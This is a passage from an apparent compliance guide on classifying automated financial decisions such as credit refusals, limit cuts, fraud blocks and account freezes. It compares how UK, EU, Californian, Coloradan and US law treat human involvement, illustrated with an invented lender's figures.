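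The reviewer should apply these criteria to every decision about a person. The ICO considers spot checks insufficient because nobody looks at the cases outside the sample. Suppose a lender's software refuses 1,000 applicants and a manager checks 50 of the refusals before they go out. At most 50 of the decisions had meaningful human involvement, and the other 950 had none. The sample may still help the lender find faults in the model. The ICO also tells organisations to record how a person was involved, and the lender would need those records to show which 50 decisions the manager checked.

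The human involvement must also come before the firm applies the decision to the customer, while the reviewer can still change the result. The ICO gives the example of a bank whose software decides in real time whether to offer a customer a higher credit limit. Staff look at the case only if the customer challenges the outcome, so the decision has no meaningful human involvement.

People who design a system or only enter its data do not count as involved in its later decisions about individual customers. The ICO contrasts them with a human resources manager who receives an automatic flag about an employee's lateness, reviews the attendance data and then decides whether to issue a warning. The manager's decision has meaningful human involvement even though software started the process.

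Firms must also consider how far a decision relies on profiling. Profiling is often complex, and a reviewer may struggle to explain or challenge the result. The more a decision depends on a score the reviewer can't explain, the more evidence the firm will need that the reviewer formed an independent view.

#### Fixed rules and significant effects

The ICO does not regard some automatic outcomes as decisions by a system. If a business decides in advance which payment cards it accepts and software then rejects the others, the ICO considers that a person made the decision. To make a decision, a system has to evaluate or analyse personal information in some way.

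This exclusion could cover many simple rules in payments, but its limits are unclear. A rule that declines a payment larger than the available balance uses personal information but hardly evaluates the person. A fraud model that infers risk from someone's spending plainly evaluates them, even if staff chose the score that triggers a decline. A rule with forty conditions about a customer's travel, shopping and past disputes falls between the two, because staff wrote every condition in advance but together the conditions amount to a judgement about the customer.

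A decline under any of these rules stays in the register as fully automated, whether or not the UK articles apply to it. The legal answer can go in the field for the required class and its source. That answer might differ for an EU customer, because the CJEU reads "decision" broadly.

The outcome must also be significant. The ICO's factors for judging significance include effects on someone's finances, such as their creditworthiness and access to a bank account. If an outcome such as an account freeze significantly affects only some customers, the ICO advises applying the safeguards to everyone unless the firm can reliably identify those customers.

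### Whether the UK reform weakens protection

Critics mainly object that the reform reverses the default. Under the old article, a firm had to find an exception before it automated a significant decision, but under the new ones it can usually go ahead, and much of the customer's protection comes afterwards, if the customer objects. People who don't know that software refused them, or who have no time to argue, get little from a right to contest the refusal.

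At the invented lender, the supplier's fraud check refused 5,200 applicants. Only 85 of them (1.6%) asked for a review, and the lender reversed 20 of those refusals. Nobody knows how many of the other 5,115 refusals were also wrong, since applicants who ask for a review may have stronger cases than those who don't.

Critics also point out that the stricter rule for sensitive data does not cover every proxy for it, such as a postcode or a pattern of purchases that may reveal something about a person's religion or health. Article 22D also lets ministers make regulations on what counts as meaningful human involvement, so a future government could lower the standard without passing a new Act.

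The government argues that the old exceptions were narrow and uncertain, and discouraged organisations from automating decisions that would benefit customers. An applicant may prefer an answer in ten seconds to one in three days. The safeguards still apply to every significant automated decision, and the law now says that a decision is "solely automated" if it has no meaningful human involvement, a test the old article left to guidance. This makes it harder for a firm to avoid the rules by adding a clerk who plays no real part in the decision.

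Both sides have a point, and the reform's effect will differ between decisions. For online loan applications, many firms could already argue that automation was necessary for the contract, so the reform may change little. The reform matters more where that argument was weak. The critics are right that protection now relies more on customers coming forward. A firm can test how much this harms its own customers by reviewing a random sample of unchallenged refusals.

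### California

California's privacy regulator finalised its rules on automated decision-making technology in July 2025, and the state approved them that September. According to Rijo, the duties start to apply on 1 January 2027. The rules cover technology that processes personal information and uses computation to replace or substantially replace human decision-making. A business substantially replaces human decision-making when it uses the technology's output to decide without human involvement.

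Under the rules, a person's role counts as human involvement only if they know how to interpret and use the output, review and analyse it along with any other information relevant to the decision, and have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis. These requirements are close to the ICO's list, and a reviewer who meets one set will often meet the other.

The duties apply to significant decisions, which include decisions to provide or deny financial or lending services. That category covers credit, deposit accounts and the transmission of funds, so on its face it includes much of a payments firm's work. The business must tell consumers before it uses the technology, explain its use on request and let them opt out. It need not offer the opt-out if consumers can appeal to a human reviewer who has the authority to overturn the decision.

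Much of this will not apply to banks and payments firms. California's privacy statute exempts personal information subject to the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, the federal law on financial privacy. This generally includes the information a consumer gives a bank to get a personal account or loan. But the statute exempts only that data, not the bank as a whole. The federal privacy rules protect only people who obtain financial products for personal, family or household purposes, so the Californian rules may still cover a sole trader's application for a business account.

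A firm should therefore work out which data each decision uses before entering a Californian requirement in the register. If the rules apply and the firm lets customers appeal to a person, the required class is "fully automated", with review on request recorded separately. If the firm offers the opt-out instead, it needs a different route, with its own entry, for customers who opt out.

### Colorado

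Colorado's SB 26-189 also applies from 1 January 2027. It covers tools that "materially influence" a decision, even if a person makes that decision. An underwriter who studies every file and treats the model's score as one important consideration could meet California's test for human involvement and still be using a tool that the Colorado law covers.

In a firm's register, a decision's actual class is separate from the legal duties that apply to it. When a tool makes a recommendation and an underwriter decides, the actual class is recommendation-only, but the firm may still owe the customer the protections that Colorado attaches to the tool. These include human review on request, which does not change the decision's required class to "mandatory human review".

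A firm that looked only at its fully automated decisions would therefore miss some of its Colorado duties. It also needs to search the register for recommendation-only entries and for reviewed decisions in which the reviewer sees a score. The law has exemptions, so the legal team should check whether any apply to the firm's status or products before adding any duty. Later rules or court decisions could change how the law applies, so each Colorado entry should carry the date of the last legal check.

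### One clerk under four regimes

A lender's software gives 5,000 applications low scores, and a clerk reviews them before the lender replies. The clerk refuses 4,900 and approves 100, agreeing with the score in 98% of cases. That figure alone does not show whether the software made the decisions.

Two clerks who work very differently could produce the same agreement rate. One spends about ten minutes on each file, reads the bank statements and can approve a loan without asking anyone. This clerk agrees with the model so often because the model is usually right about low scores, and the 100 approvals went to applicants whose income it had misread. The other clerk confirms each refusal in eight seconds without opening the file, and made the 100 approvals because a branch manager telephoned on behalf of the customer.

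| Regime | The clerk reads every file | The clerk confirms without reading |
|---|---|---|
| EU, score from an outside agency | The agency's score may be an automated decision, though the lender's refusal probably is not | The agency's score may be an automated decision, and the lender's refusal is one too |
| EU, lender's own score | Probably a human decision, but SCHUFA leaves some doubt | Solely automated |
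| UK | Meaningful involvement, if the clerk also has suitable training | Solely automated |
| California | Human involvement, so outside the rules | Inside the rules, unless the Gramm-Leach-Bliley exemption covers the data |
| Colorado | The tool probably materially influences the decision, so the law applies unless an exemption does | The law applies unless an exemption does |

The 98% rate matters most in the first row. In SCHUFA, the CJEU relied on a finding that a low score led to refusal in almost all cases, and 4,900 refusals out of 5,000 could well fit that description. The clerk's diligence helps the lender show that its decision was not automated, but it may not help the agency. Under the UK draft, which sets no agreement rate, the result depends on what the clerk did in each case.

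Despite the manager's calls, every refusal by the second lender was fully automated. Someone considered those 100 applications, but they were all approved, and nobody considered the other 4,900. A 2% override rate across the whole queue would hide this, because it would look like evidence that the clerk exercised judgement.

The first clerk's decisions are classed as recommendation-only, or as mandatory human review if the lender's policy requires the check. Their actual class stays the same even if a court would treat the agency's score as an automated decision. The lender should note that legal risk beside the required class.

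### Questions that give the actual class

A firm can find the actual class of each outcome in the register by answering the following questions in order. If an answer differs between cases, the entry needs to be split.

1. When did the outcome take effect for the customer? Take the time from the logs, and disregard appeals, complaints and anything else that happened later.
2. Did a person receive the case before then, while the outcome could still change? If not, the decision is fully automated. People who built the system, set its threshold or typed in the data do not count.
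3. Could that person have changed the outcome on their own authority? If not, keep looking for someone who could have and who received the case in time. If there was nobody, the decision is fully automated.
4. Did the person have the relevant facts, and enough training to question the software's output? If not, the decision is fully automated.
5. Did the person consider this particular case? A spot check counts only for the cases in the sample. If the person did not consider it, or the firm has no evidence either way, record the decision as fully automated.
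6. Does a law or the firm's policy forbid the outcome from taking effect until a person has considered the case? If so, the actual class is mandatory human review. If not, and the person decided with a score, flag or proposal from software, it is recommendation-only.

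## Credit decisions

Credit law regulates how lenders assess applicants and explain refusals, but it rarely requires a person to make the decision. The law in the European Union, the United Kingdom and the United States therefore allows most credit decisions to be classed as fully automated. The main legal exception is the EU's GDPR, which requires a person to make significant decisions unless one of the three exemptions in Article 22 applies. A lender's own policy may require more human involvement.

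### The outcomes to classify

Lenders automate approvals more readily than other outcomes, but an approval can be for less than the customer requested. If Ana had asked for a limit of £3,000 and software had offered her £1,500, the firm would have approved her application but refused half the limit she wanted. The register should list these lower offers as a separate outcome, because US law can treat them like refusals.

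Refusals need the most tracing because many routes can produce one. Limit increases may start with a customer's request or the lender's offer. Limit cuts start with the lender, often in an overnight job, and the customer may already depend on the credit.

A pay-later lender pays the shop and collects the money from the shopper afterwards, often in a few instalments. The lender has only seconds to decide because the shopper is waiting at the till or on a checkout page, so in practice these decisions are nearly always fully automated. Sending doubtful cases to an underwriter would lose most of those sales. The practical alternative is to refuse at once and let the shopper ask for a review later.

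### Article 18(8) of the Consumer Credit Directive

The European Union's second Consumer Credit Directive, *Directive (EU) 2023/2225* (2023), applies from 20 November 2026. It covers many small loans that the old directive left out. The Hamburg institute iff (2026), which studies financial services, considers the extension to loans under €200 probably the most important change. The new rules also cover pay-later credit from firms such as Klarna and PayPal (*Ab November 2026*, a German news article).

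Under Article 18, a lender must thoroughly assess whether a consumer can repay before it agrees to lend. The lender needs relevant and accurate information about income, expenses and other finances. It may not use information from social networks or sensitive data such as health data, and it may not rely on credit history alone. It may lend only if the assessment indicates that the consumer is likely to repay as agreed.

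Article 18(8) applies when this assessment "involves the use of automated processing of personal data". The consumer can then request and obtain human intervention, which consists of three rights:

- to get a clear explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effect on the decision;
- to give the lender their own point of view;
- to request a review of both the assessment and the decision on granting the credit.

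These rights do not ban automated refusals, because a review happens only if the consumer requests one after a decision. Article 18(9) also requires the lender to inform a refused applicant without delay and, where applicable, to disclose that the assessment used automated processing, and to explain the right to human assessment and how to contest the decision. The legislators evidently expected such refusals to reach consumers before any review. The required class in the register therefore remains fully automated, with review on request added.

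The right in Article 18(8) applies more widely than Article 22 of the GDPR, which covers only decisions based solely on automated processing. An applicant can use it even when an underwriter reviewed the file and decided independently, if a credit score formed part of the assessment. Recommendation-only entries and entries with mandatory human review therefore need a completed "review on request" field too. A customer who received a smaller loan than requested could also use the right, because it is not limited to refusals.

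The directive does not specify when a consumer may first make the request. Most will ask after a refusal, but an applicant could ask on the application form. The safest course is to send such an application to a person before deciding it, and to record this route separately in the register.

The lender may lend only after a favourable assessment, so a reviewer also cannot approve a loan out of sympathy. The reviewer has to find something that changes the assessment, such as income that the software missed. A review team therefore needs access to the applicant's documents and the authority to redo the calculation.

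Requests for review will probably increase once every refusal notice mentions the right to one. If 10% of the 5,200 applicants refused by the invented lender's fraud supplier had asked for a review, instead of 1.6%, there would have been 520 reviews that month. At 20 minutes each, they would have taken about 173 hours, more than one full-time employee could work.

### National transposition

A directive takes effect through national laws, and an untransposed directive does not by itself impose duties on a private lender. The register should therefore cite the national provision as the source of each consumer's rights. Countries were at different stages as the November deadline approached:

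- **Germany**'s parliament passed its act on 17 April 2026, according to the law professor Omlor, in *Problemschwerpunkte des reformierten Verbraucherdarlehensrechts*. The official gazette published it on 18 May as the Bundesgesetzblatt's *Gesetz zur Umsetzung der Richtlinie (EU) 2023/2225 über Verbraucherkreditverträge* (2026). The new rules apply from 20 November.
- **Austria** has a new consumer credit act that applies from the same day, according to the retailers' association in the Handelsverband's *EU-Verbraucherkreditrichtlinie* (2026).
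- **France and Slovakia** have fully transposed the directive, according to the regulatory tracker in Vixio's *Mapping EU Legislation*.
- **Ireland** had not published its law by May 2026, as the law firm A&L Goodbody noted.
- **Estonia** missed the deadline for adopting its law in November 2025, and the European Commission's *JAN2026-NON-COM CYCLE* (2026) lists an infringement case against it.

On 22 November, Radar Digital's *BNPL in the EU* (2026) still described implementation as varying between countries. A lender operating in several countries should recheck each one before relying on a single European template.

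The national laws should not differ much in substance. According to the Austrian Parliament's notes on its bill, the directive is fully harmonising, so a country may not depart from it in the areas it covers, even to protect consumers better. A report by the Bundestag, the German parliament, describes the same principle. A country would therefore struggle to turn Article 18(8) into a general ban on automated refusals.

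Older credit agreements complicate the register because the previous directive continues to apply to some of those made before 20 November 2026, according to Bandini (2023), in *European Union*. The firm's legal team should confirm which rules apply to a credit line opened in October, particularly if the customer and lender now agree to raise the limit.

### KSV1870 and the limits of automation

Article 22 of the GDPR applies alongside the directive, so a lender that refuses applicants automatically must still qualify for one of the article's exceptions. An Austrian case shows that a lender may qualify for an exception even if the credit agency that supplies the score does not.

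A consumer applied online for a contract with Unsere Wasserkraft, an energy supplier that used a score from the credit agency KSV1870. The supplier confirmed the application, then rejected it within about a minute. The Austrian data protection authority reconstructed the process and found that no person took part in the rejection. According to the legal blog datenschutz notizen, the authority ruled on both companies in September 2025.

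Following the reasoning in SCHUFA, the authority held that KSV1870 had made an automated decision of its own, because the supplier relied on KSV1870's score as a decisive criterion. The agency had neither a contract with the consumer nor explicit consent, and no law authorised the decision. The authority therefore prohibited the agency from calculating scores from the complainant's data for use in automated decisions unless the complainant consented.

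The energy supplier's rejection was also an automated decision, but the authority accepted that automation was necessary for entering into the contract. It reprimanded the supplier only for telling the consumer too little about the automated decision and its logic.

A lender could cite this ruling to support automated refusals of online loan applications. The ruling is not conclusive, because it concerned an energy contract and one authority's view of what is necessary for a contract. The prohibition covered only one person's data, but if other customers of the agency complain successfully, a lender could lose access to the scores its automated process depends on.

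More complaints are plausible. datenschutz notizen reports that noyb, a privacy organisation based in Vienna, coordinated requests by 2,440 people for their data from another agency, CRIF. noyb evaluated more than 40,000 query records, including over 28,000 scores that CRIF had passed on.

A lender can reduce this risk by having a person weigh the agency's score alongside other evidence, or by using its own model. It can also ask applicants to consent to the agency's scoring, as long as those who decline can still get a loan.

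### Limit increases and cuts in the EU

Article 18(10) requires a lender to reassess the consumer using updated information before granting any significant increase in the total amount of credit. It does not require a person to carry out the reassessment. A lender can therefore raise limits automatically if an exception in Article 22 applies or the increase has no significant effect on the customer. But an overnight job that raises limits using last year's income figures would breach Article 18(10).

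Limit cuts are harder to automate than refusals. A new applicant cannot get a loan without a decision, so the contract exception is easier to argue for a refusal. An existing customer already has a contract, and the lender would have to show that performing it requires the limit cut to be automated. If the cut significantly affects the customer and the legal team cannot establish an exception, the lender must classify the decision as mandatory human review.

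Article 18(7) separately bars a lender from cancelling or changing an agreement to the consumer's detriment because the lender carried out the original assessment incorrectly, unless the consumer knowingly withheld or falsified information. A lender that discovers a fault in its credit model therefore cannot correct past mistakes by cutting all customers' limits, even if a person reviews each cut.

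Under the German act, a lender must also give at least 30 days' notice before it ends or reduces an agreed overdraft. If the customer has already used the credit being withdrawn, the lender must offer repayment in twelve equal monthly instalments before it enforces the debt. The notice period leaves time for a person to consider the case before the change takes effect.

If an overnight job proposed reducing 3,000 overdrafts and each review took six minutes, the reviews would take 300 hours, or about a month for two full-time employees. The decision is no longer fully automated if the reviewers consider each case before its reduction takes effect and can stop it, but it is still fully automated if the job sends the notices and nobody looks at the cases before day 30.

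### What an explanation must contain

Even a lawful automated refusal can lead to a fine if the firm cannot explain it. On 30 September 2025, Hamburg's data protection commissioner announced a €492,000 fine against a financial company. The company's software had rejected credit card applications from creditworthy applicants without human intervention. When the applicants asked why, the company failed to explain the decisions adequately.

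Clyde & Co's *Lessons from Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection and Freedom of Information’s €492,000* (2025) attributes the fine to breaches of applicants' rights to information and access. The commissioner did not fine the company simply for automating refusals, and reduced the fine because the company cooperated. A human reviewer might have caught some of the poor refusals, but the company would still have had to properly answer applicants who asked.

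In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), a mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because an automated check by Dun & Bradstreet indicated that she was a poor credit risk. The CJEU held that an explanation of the procedure and principles behind such a check must let the person understand which of their data the company used and how.

The court suggested that a company might explain how far different personal data would have changed the result. For example, a lender could tell an applicant that existing repayments took up 45% of their income, and that its model would have approved the same application if the share had been below 35%. Sending the customer the mathematical formula would not be enough, nor would a detailed account of every step if an ordinary reader could not follow it.

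To give that kind of explanation, the lender has to keep the data, model version and threshold it used for each decision. The lender may have changed the model between the refusal and the customer's request, so a current copy is not enough. The evidence field in the register should show where staff can find these records.

### The AI Act and human oversight

The EU's AI Act puts stricter duties on AI systems that it classifies as high-risk. These include systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness or establish their credit scores, except those used to detect financial fraud. An AI model used to set a consumer's credit limit or run a pay-later check is therefore high-risk. A model that assesses only companies falls outside this category.

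The fraud exception may apply even when an applicant is refused credit. At the invented lender, the supplier's software refused 5,200 applicants because it classified their applications as probably fraudulent. If the software only detects fraud, it probably falls within the exception. If the lender also used the fraud score to estimate whether applicants would repay, the lender would find it much harder to rely on the exception for that use. The exception does not affect the applicants' rights under the GDPR.

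The AI Act's duties for high-risk credit systems now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, attributes the delay to late preparation of technical standards and national supervisory arrangements. The delay does not postpone firms' duties under the GDPR or the Consumer Credit Directive.

Two articles of the AI Act deal with human oversight, and they require less than readers might assume. Article 14 requires providers, the companies that develop high-risk systems, to design each system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. For example, those people should be able to understand the system's limits, notice when they are relying on it too much, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it.

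Article 26 covers deployers of high-risk systems, such as lenders. A deployer must assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also tell people that it is using such a system to make, or help make, decisions about them.

Neither article requires a person to approve every credit decision. Article 14 does have a similar rule for remote biometric identification, which means identifying people at a distance from features such as their faces. With limited exceptions, at least two people must separately verify a match before the deployer acts on it. Since the legislators stated this requirement for biometric identification but not for credit scoring, it would be hard to argue that they implied it for credit scoring.

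Article 14 requires the system to make it possible, in proportion to the circumstances, for an overseer to disregard the output "in any particular situation". That phrase is the best argument for a stricter reading, but it doesn't require someone to watch each case, because an overseer can reverse an outcome after it has taken effect.

Suppose a lender's head of credit risk oversees its lending model, checks refusal rates every morning, investigates unusual cases and can switch the model off. This may be suitable oversight for a well-tested model used for small loans, but the refusals are still fully automated because nobody considers each application. The register should record the overseer's name and powers without changing the decisions' class.

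Article 86 of the AI Act also gives people a right to an explanation of the system's role in certain decisions. Clyde & Co note that this right may apply even when a decision falls outside Article 22 of the GDPR. But Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already provide the right. For consumer loans, Article 18(8) of the directive now requires an explanation whenever the assessment involves automated processing, so Article 86 may add little. Article 86 is also in a different chapter from Articles 14 and 26, so the legal team should confirm its start date separately.

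### The European Banking Authority's mapping

Banks already have duties to govern their credit models, keep records and manage risk. In November 2025 the European Banking Authority (EBA), the EU's banking regulator, published a comparison of those duties with the AI Act's requirements for credit scoring. The EBA found no significant contradictions between the AI Act and EU banking and payments law, though it expected that firms would need some effort to comply with both together. It saw no immediate need to write new guidelines or revise its existing ones.

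This supports extending existing controls to AI instead of building a parallel set. The AI Act partly allows this. A bank that complies with financial law on internal governance automatically meets Article 26's duty to monitor a high-risk system, but it must still assign human oversight to competent people and give them authority.

The EBA compared bodies of law and did not examine how banks make decisions in practice. A bank may have an approved model, a risk committee and complete documentation, yet automatically refuse applicants whose cases time out in its review queue. The lack of conflict between the laws also does not make human review mandatory, because neither the AI Act's oversight duties nor ordinary model governance requires a person to consider each application.

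### The United Kingdom

The second Consumer Credit Directive does not apply in the United Kingdom. The FCA requires lenders to assess whether a consumer can afford the credit before lending or significantly raising a credit limit, but it does not require a person to do the assessment. Under the new UK data protection articles, a lender can usually fully automate a significant credit decision if it provides the required safeguards.

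The FCA's rules now cover pay-later lending too. Witherden described the stronger protections for shoppers in *7 things you need to know about new 'buy now, pay later'* (July 2026). A lender can still let software alone make the decision at the till, but the same safeguards apply if a refusal significantly affects the customer.

### Adverse action notices in the United States

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act, the federal law against discrimination in lending, requires US lenders to explain refusals. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) sets out the detailed rules in Regulation B, which generally requires an adverse action notice when a lender refuses credit, closes an account or changes its terms unfavourably for some customers.

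The CFPB's *§ 1002.9 Notifications* gives the lender 30 days from receiving a completed application to notify the applicant of its decision. For adverse action on an existing account, the lender has 30 days from taking the action. The notice must state specific reasons or tell the applicant how to request them. The applicant has 60 days to ask, and the lender then has 30 days to answer.

The lender must give the principal reasons for its decision. It cannot just say that the applicant failed its internal standards or did not reach a qualifying score, but it need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. For example, the notice may give "length of residence" as a reason without adding that the applicant had lived at the address for too short a time. An explanation that satisfies this rule might therefore not be detailed enough for the CJEU.

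Regulation B does not require a person to review an application before the lender refuses it. The CFPB's official interpretation, *Comment for 1002.9*, expressly discusses systems that deny credit automatically because of a factor such as a past bankruptcy. The lender must disclose that factor. The required class for a refusal under Regulation B is therefore fully automated.

The actual class still affects what the notice must contain. If an application is refused on the score alone, the reasons must come from the factors in the score. If an applicant passes the scoring stage and an underwriter then refuses the application, the reasons must come from the factors the underwriter considered. If the score falls in the review band and an underwriter refuses the application, the CFPB requires reasons from both stages.

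A lender that misclassifies how it refused applications may send applicants inaccurate notices. Suppose its register shows that an underwriter considers every case in the review band, but the software automatically refuses cases that time out. A notice citing the underwriter's concerns about one of those applicants' employment would be false if no underwriter had opened the file.

If an application is incomplete, a lender may ask for the missing information, set a reasonable deadline and warn that it will not consider the application further without a reply. If the applicant replies in time, the lender must make a decision and notify the applicant. A queue rule that closes the case when no reply arrives may be lawful, but the lender would breach its duty if the rule closed the case because staff had not opened a timely reply.

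#### Offers, limits and purchases

If a lender offers less credit than the customer requested and the customer accepts, the offer does not count as adverse action. If the customer does not accept, the lender must generally explain its decision as it would a refusal. The lender can include the smaller offer and the reasons for rejecting the original request in one notice.

The definition in the Code of Federal Regulations (2020) also includes a refusal to raise a limit, but only if the customer applied for the increase. Cutting one customer's limit is normally an unfavourable change and requires a notice, unless the cut relates to inactivity, default or delinquency on the account. The lender can send the notice after the cut takes effect, so Regulation B does not create a review period like the one for German overdrafts.

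The rule usually doesn't cover declined purchases. The CFPB's *Comment for 1002.2* gives examples such as a purchase that exceeds the credit limit or looks fraudulent. If an earlier limit cut caused the decline, the cut may require a notice even though the decline doesn't, which is another reason to list the two decisions separately.

Regulation B treats a right to defer payment of a debt as credit, regardless of the number of instalments or whether the lender charges for it. Refusing a new customer's application for a pay-later plan is probably adverse action, but declining one purchase by an existing customer with a standing spending limit probably is not. The lender should check what the customer applied for, since both refusals may produce the same message on the checkout page.

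#### Changes in 2025 and 2026

On 12 May 2025 the CFPB withdrew a large body of guidance. The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists its 2022 circular on credit decisions that use complex algorithms, its 2023 circular on sample forms for adverse action notices, and an opinion on unfavourable changes to existing credit. The withdrawals removed the CFPB's explanations of how the law applies to these cases, but Regulation B still requires lenders to give specific reasons. A lender therefore cannot excuse a vague notice by arguing that its model is too complicated to explain.

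The CFPB then amended Regulation B, effective 21 July 2026. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* lists three main changes. The new rule removes liability for disparate impact, which occurs when a policy that is neutral on its face has unequal effects on protected groups. It also narrows the ban on discouraging applicants and restricts special credit programmes for disadvantaged groups.

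The National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy organisation, argues in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* that the three changes seriously weaken enforcement against discrimination. The changes may give lenders less legal reason to check how automated refusals affect different groups. But none of them concerns adverse action notices or alters whether a credit decision must be classed as automated, advisory or subject to human review.

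State law may add duties. Colorado, for example, requires human review on request from 1 January 2027. The lender should record those duties separately and keep the class required under federal law as fully automated.

### Required classes for credit decisions

The table shows the class that the law requires for consumer credit decisions, though a lender's policy may be stricter. For the EU, "conditional" means fully automated if the decision has no significant effect or an exception in Article 22 applies, and mandatory human review otherwise. The UK entries assume that the lender provides the safeguards and that no restriction on sensitive data applies.

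| Decision | EU | UK | US | Source of the requirement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval, including an offer of less credit | Conditional | Fully automated | Fully automated | EU: GDPR Article 22 and Directive 2023/2225, Article 18. UK: Articles 22A to 22D and FCA affordability rules. US: Regulation B, with a notice if the customer does not accept a smaller offer |
| Refusal of a new application | Conditional; the contract exception is easiest to argue here | Fully automated | Fully automated | EU: GDPR Article 22, with review on request under Article 18(8) of the directive. UK: Articles 22A to 22D. US: Regulation B, with specific reasons |
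| Limit increase | Conditional; reassess before a significant increase | Fully automated | Fully automated | EU: GDPR Article 22 and Article 18(10) of the directive. UK: Articles 22A to 22D and FCA affordability rules. US: no reviewer required by Regulation B |
| Refusal of a requested increase | Conditional | Fully automated | Fully automated | EU: GDPR Article 22; legal team to confirm whether Article 18(8) applies. UK: Articles 22A to 22D. US: Regulation B, with specific reasons |
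| Limit cut | Conditional; the contract exception is harder to establish | Fully automated | Fully automated | EU: GDPR Article 22, with national notice rules such as Germany's for overdrafts. UK: Articles 22A to 22D. US: Regulation B, usually with a notice |
| Pay-later refusal at the till | Conditional | Fully automated | Fully automated | EU: GDPR Article 22 and Article 18(8) of the directive. UK: Articles 22A to 22D and FCA rules. US: Regulation B, with a notice if the lender refused an application for credit |

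## Fraud blocks, account freezes and refund claims

Firms often record every action against suspected fraud as a "fraud block", whether they declined a card payment, held a transfer, froze an account or refused a refund. A person has time to consider some of these decisions before they take effect but not others, so a single entry for all four will misclassify at least one.

### How the four decisions differ

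A card payment leaves the least time for a decision, because the firm has to respond to the shop's terminal within a second or two. A wrong decline often does little harm, since the customer may have another card, but it can strand someone who has only one card and needs a train ticket home. That customer can try again once the firm lifts the block, but may have missed the train by then.

Card declines are fully automated in practice, and a person can help only afterwards. Suppose a bank handles two million card payments a day and its software flags 0.5% of them as suspicious. Analysts who spent three minutes on each of those 10,000 payments would need 500 hours a day. Even if the bank hired enough analysts, each affected shopper would still have to wait three minutes at the till.

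An ordinary bank transfer leaves more time. EU law generally gives the sending bank until the end of the next business day to get the money to the payee's bank, so an analyst can read the case. A euro instant transfer has to arrive within ten seconds, which again rules out human review. Ana might lose the flat she is trying to rent if the bank wrongly holds her payment, or £4,000 if it wrongly releases it. The bank can lift a hold in a moment, but it often can't recover released money because fraudsters move it on quickly.

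A freeze has to start quickly, or the money will leave the account. But it can last for weeks, and the harm grows as the customer misses rent, bills and wages. The firm can restore access at any time, but that does not undo a late fee or an eviction notice. Even if nobody had time to review the freeze before it began, a person can still decide whether it should continue.

A refund claim concerns money that has already left the customer's account. The firm has at least a day, and sometimes weeks, to answer, so this is the easiest of the four decisions for a person to consider. A wrong refusal can cost a customer their savings. The firm can pay later if it finds the mistake, but it may have no reason to check if the customer gives up after the first refusal.

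### Recording a freeze that starts automatically

In its draft guidance, the ICO says an automated freeze on a bank account over potential fraud can be a significant decision, because it affects the customer's finances and may have other knock-on effects. If an analyst reads the case two hours later, the original freeze still counts as fully automated. In the UK, the firm owes the customer the safeguards for significant automated decisions from the moment the freeze starts.

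The firm should record the start of the freeze and its continuation as separate decisions. The example below comes from a firm whose policy allows a freeze to last longer than 24 hours only if an investigator has considered the case.

| Field | Start of the freeze | Continuation beyond 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A fraud rule or score | The approach of the 24-hour limit |
| Who can change the outcome, and when | Nobody before it takes effect | A fraud investigator, before the limit |
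| What happens if nobody acts | The account freezes at once | The customer regains access |
| Actual class | Fully automated | Mandatory human review |
| Required class and source | Fully automated; legal team has confirmed the basis | Mandatory human review, under the firm's freeze policy |

The default matters even more here than for other decisions, because a freeze stays in force while its review is pending. If the account stays frozen when the investigator misses the time limit, continuing the freeze is in effect an automated decision, whatever the policy requires.

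Suppose the firm froze 400 accounts in November. Investigators reviewed 340 within the time limit, but did not review the other 60 (15%), which stayed frozen. Those 60 need a separate entry that lists their actual class as fully automated and their required class as mandatory human review.

A firm may hesitate to restore access automatically, since a thief could control some of those 60 accounts. It can send unread cases to a duty manager some hours before the limit, or let the customer receive wages and pay rent while the case is open. But these measures only reduce the number of cases that reach the limit unread, and the firm still has to decide what happens to the rest.

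In the EU, Article 22 of the GDPR could require a person to decide before a freeze starts, which would defeat the purpose of the freeze. The firm can argue that protecting the account is necessary to perform the contract, that a law authorises the decision, or that a freeze of a few hours does not significantly affect the customer. The last argument is much weaker for a freeze with no time limit, so a short deadline for review helps the firm legally as well as the customer.

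### The EU Payment Services Regulation

The Payment Services Regulation, which is not yet law, will set common EU rules on fraud monitoring, suspended payments and refunds. The Council of the EU adopted its position on 29 October 2026, as Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *Ue* reported that day. In *Two EU sites, two clocks*, Berryman (2026) found from the Council's results that the vote was 27 to 0.

*Victims of Fake Bank Calls Would Get Their Money Back* (The Portugal Brief, 2026) reports that the European Parliament's economic committee approved the text on 1 December and that Parliament's procedure file lists the final plenary vote for 14 December. It dates the Council's adoption to 5 November, but the Council's voting results are better evidence. Major changes are unlikely. Mondaq reports that the committee's chair promised in May to recommend the Council's position without amendment if the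 Council sent the text as it then stood.

The regulation enters into force on the twentieth day after publication, and most of it applies 21 months later. The law firm Arthur Cox (2026) notes that the rules on checking a payee's name against the account number apply after 27 months. If the regulation were published on 15 January 2027, for example, most of it would apply from 4 November 2028 and the name checks from 4 May 2029. Until then, the second Payment Services Directive (PSD2) remains in force.

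The article numbers below come from the final compromise text that the Council of the EU circulated on 17 April 2026. A firm should check them against the published version before citing them in its register.

#### Monitoring and suspended payments

Article 83 requires the payer's bank to monitor a payment for fraud before executing it, and the payee's bank to do so before making the money available. The monitoring must draw on previous payments and online access to the account, and consider risk factors such as stolen login details, the amount and known fraud methods. If the payer's bank can't show the payer that both banks monitored a payment, it must refund the amount, unless the payer acted fraudulently. The firm therefore needs a record of monitoring for each payment, including those that raised no alert.

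Under Article 65, a bank may not refuse an authorised payment that meets the conditions of the customer's contract, unless the law provides otherwise. The main exception is fraud. The payer's bank must suspend a payment if it has "objectively justified reasons" to suspect that the payment is fraudulent. Those reasons may come from monitoring or other information, but neither the check on the payee's name nor the fact that a payment is unusual is enough by itself.

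A fraud model that mainly detects departures from a customer's habits could give every house deposit a high fraud score. If a rule suspends a payment on that score alone, the bank may struggle to show that it had a justified reason. It would be in a stronger position if the software also recorded specific facts, such as that other customers had reported the payee's account for fraud.

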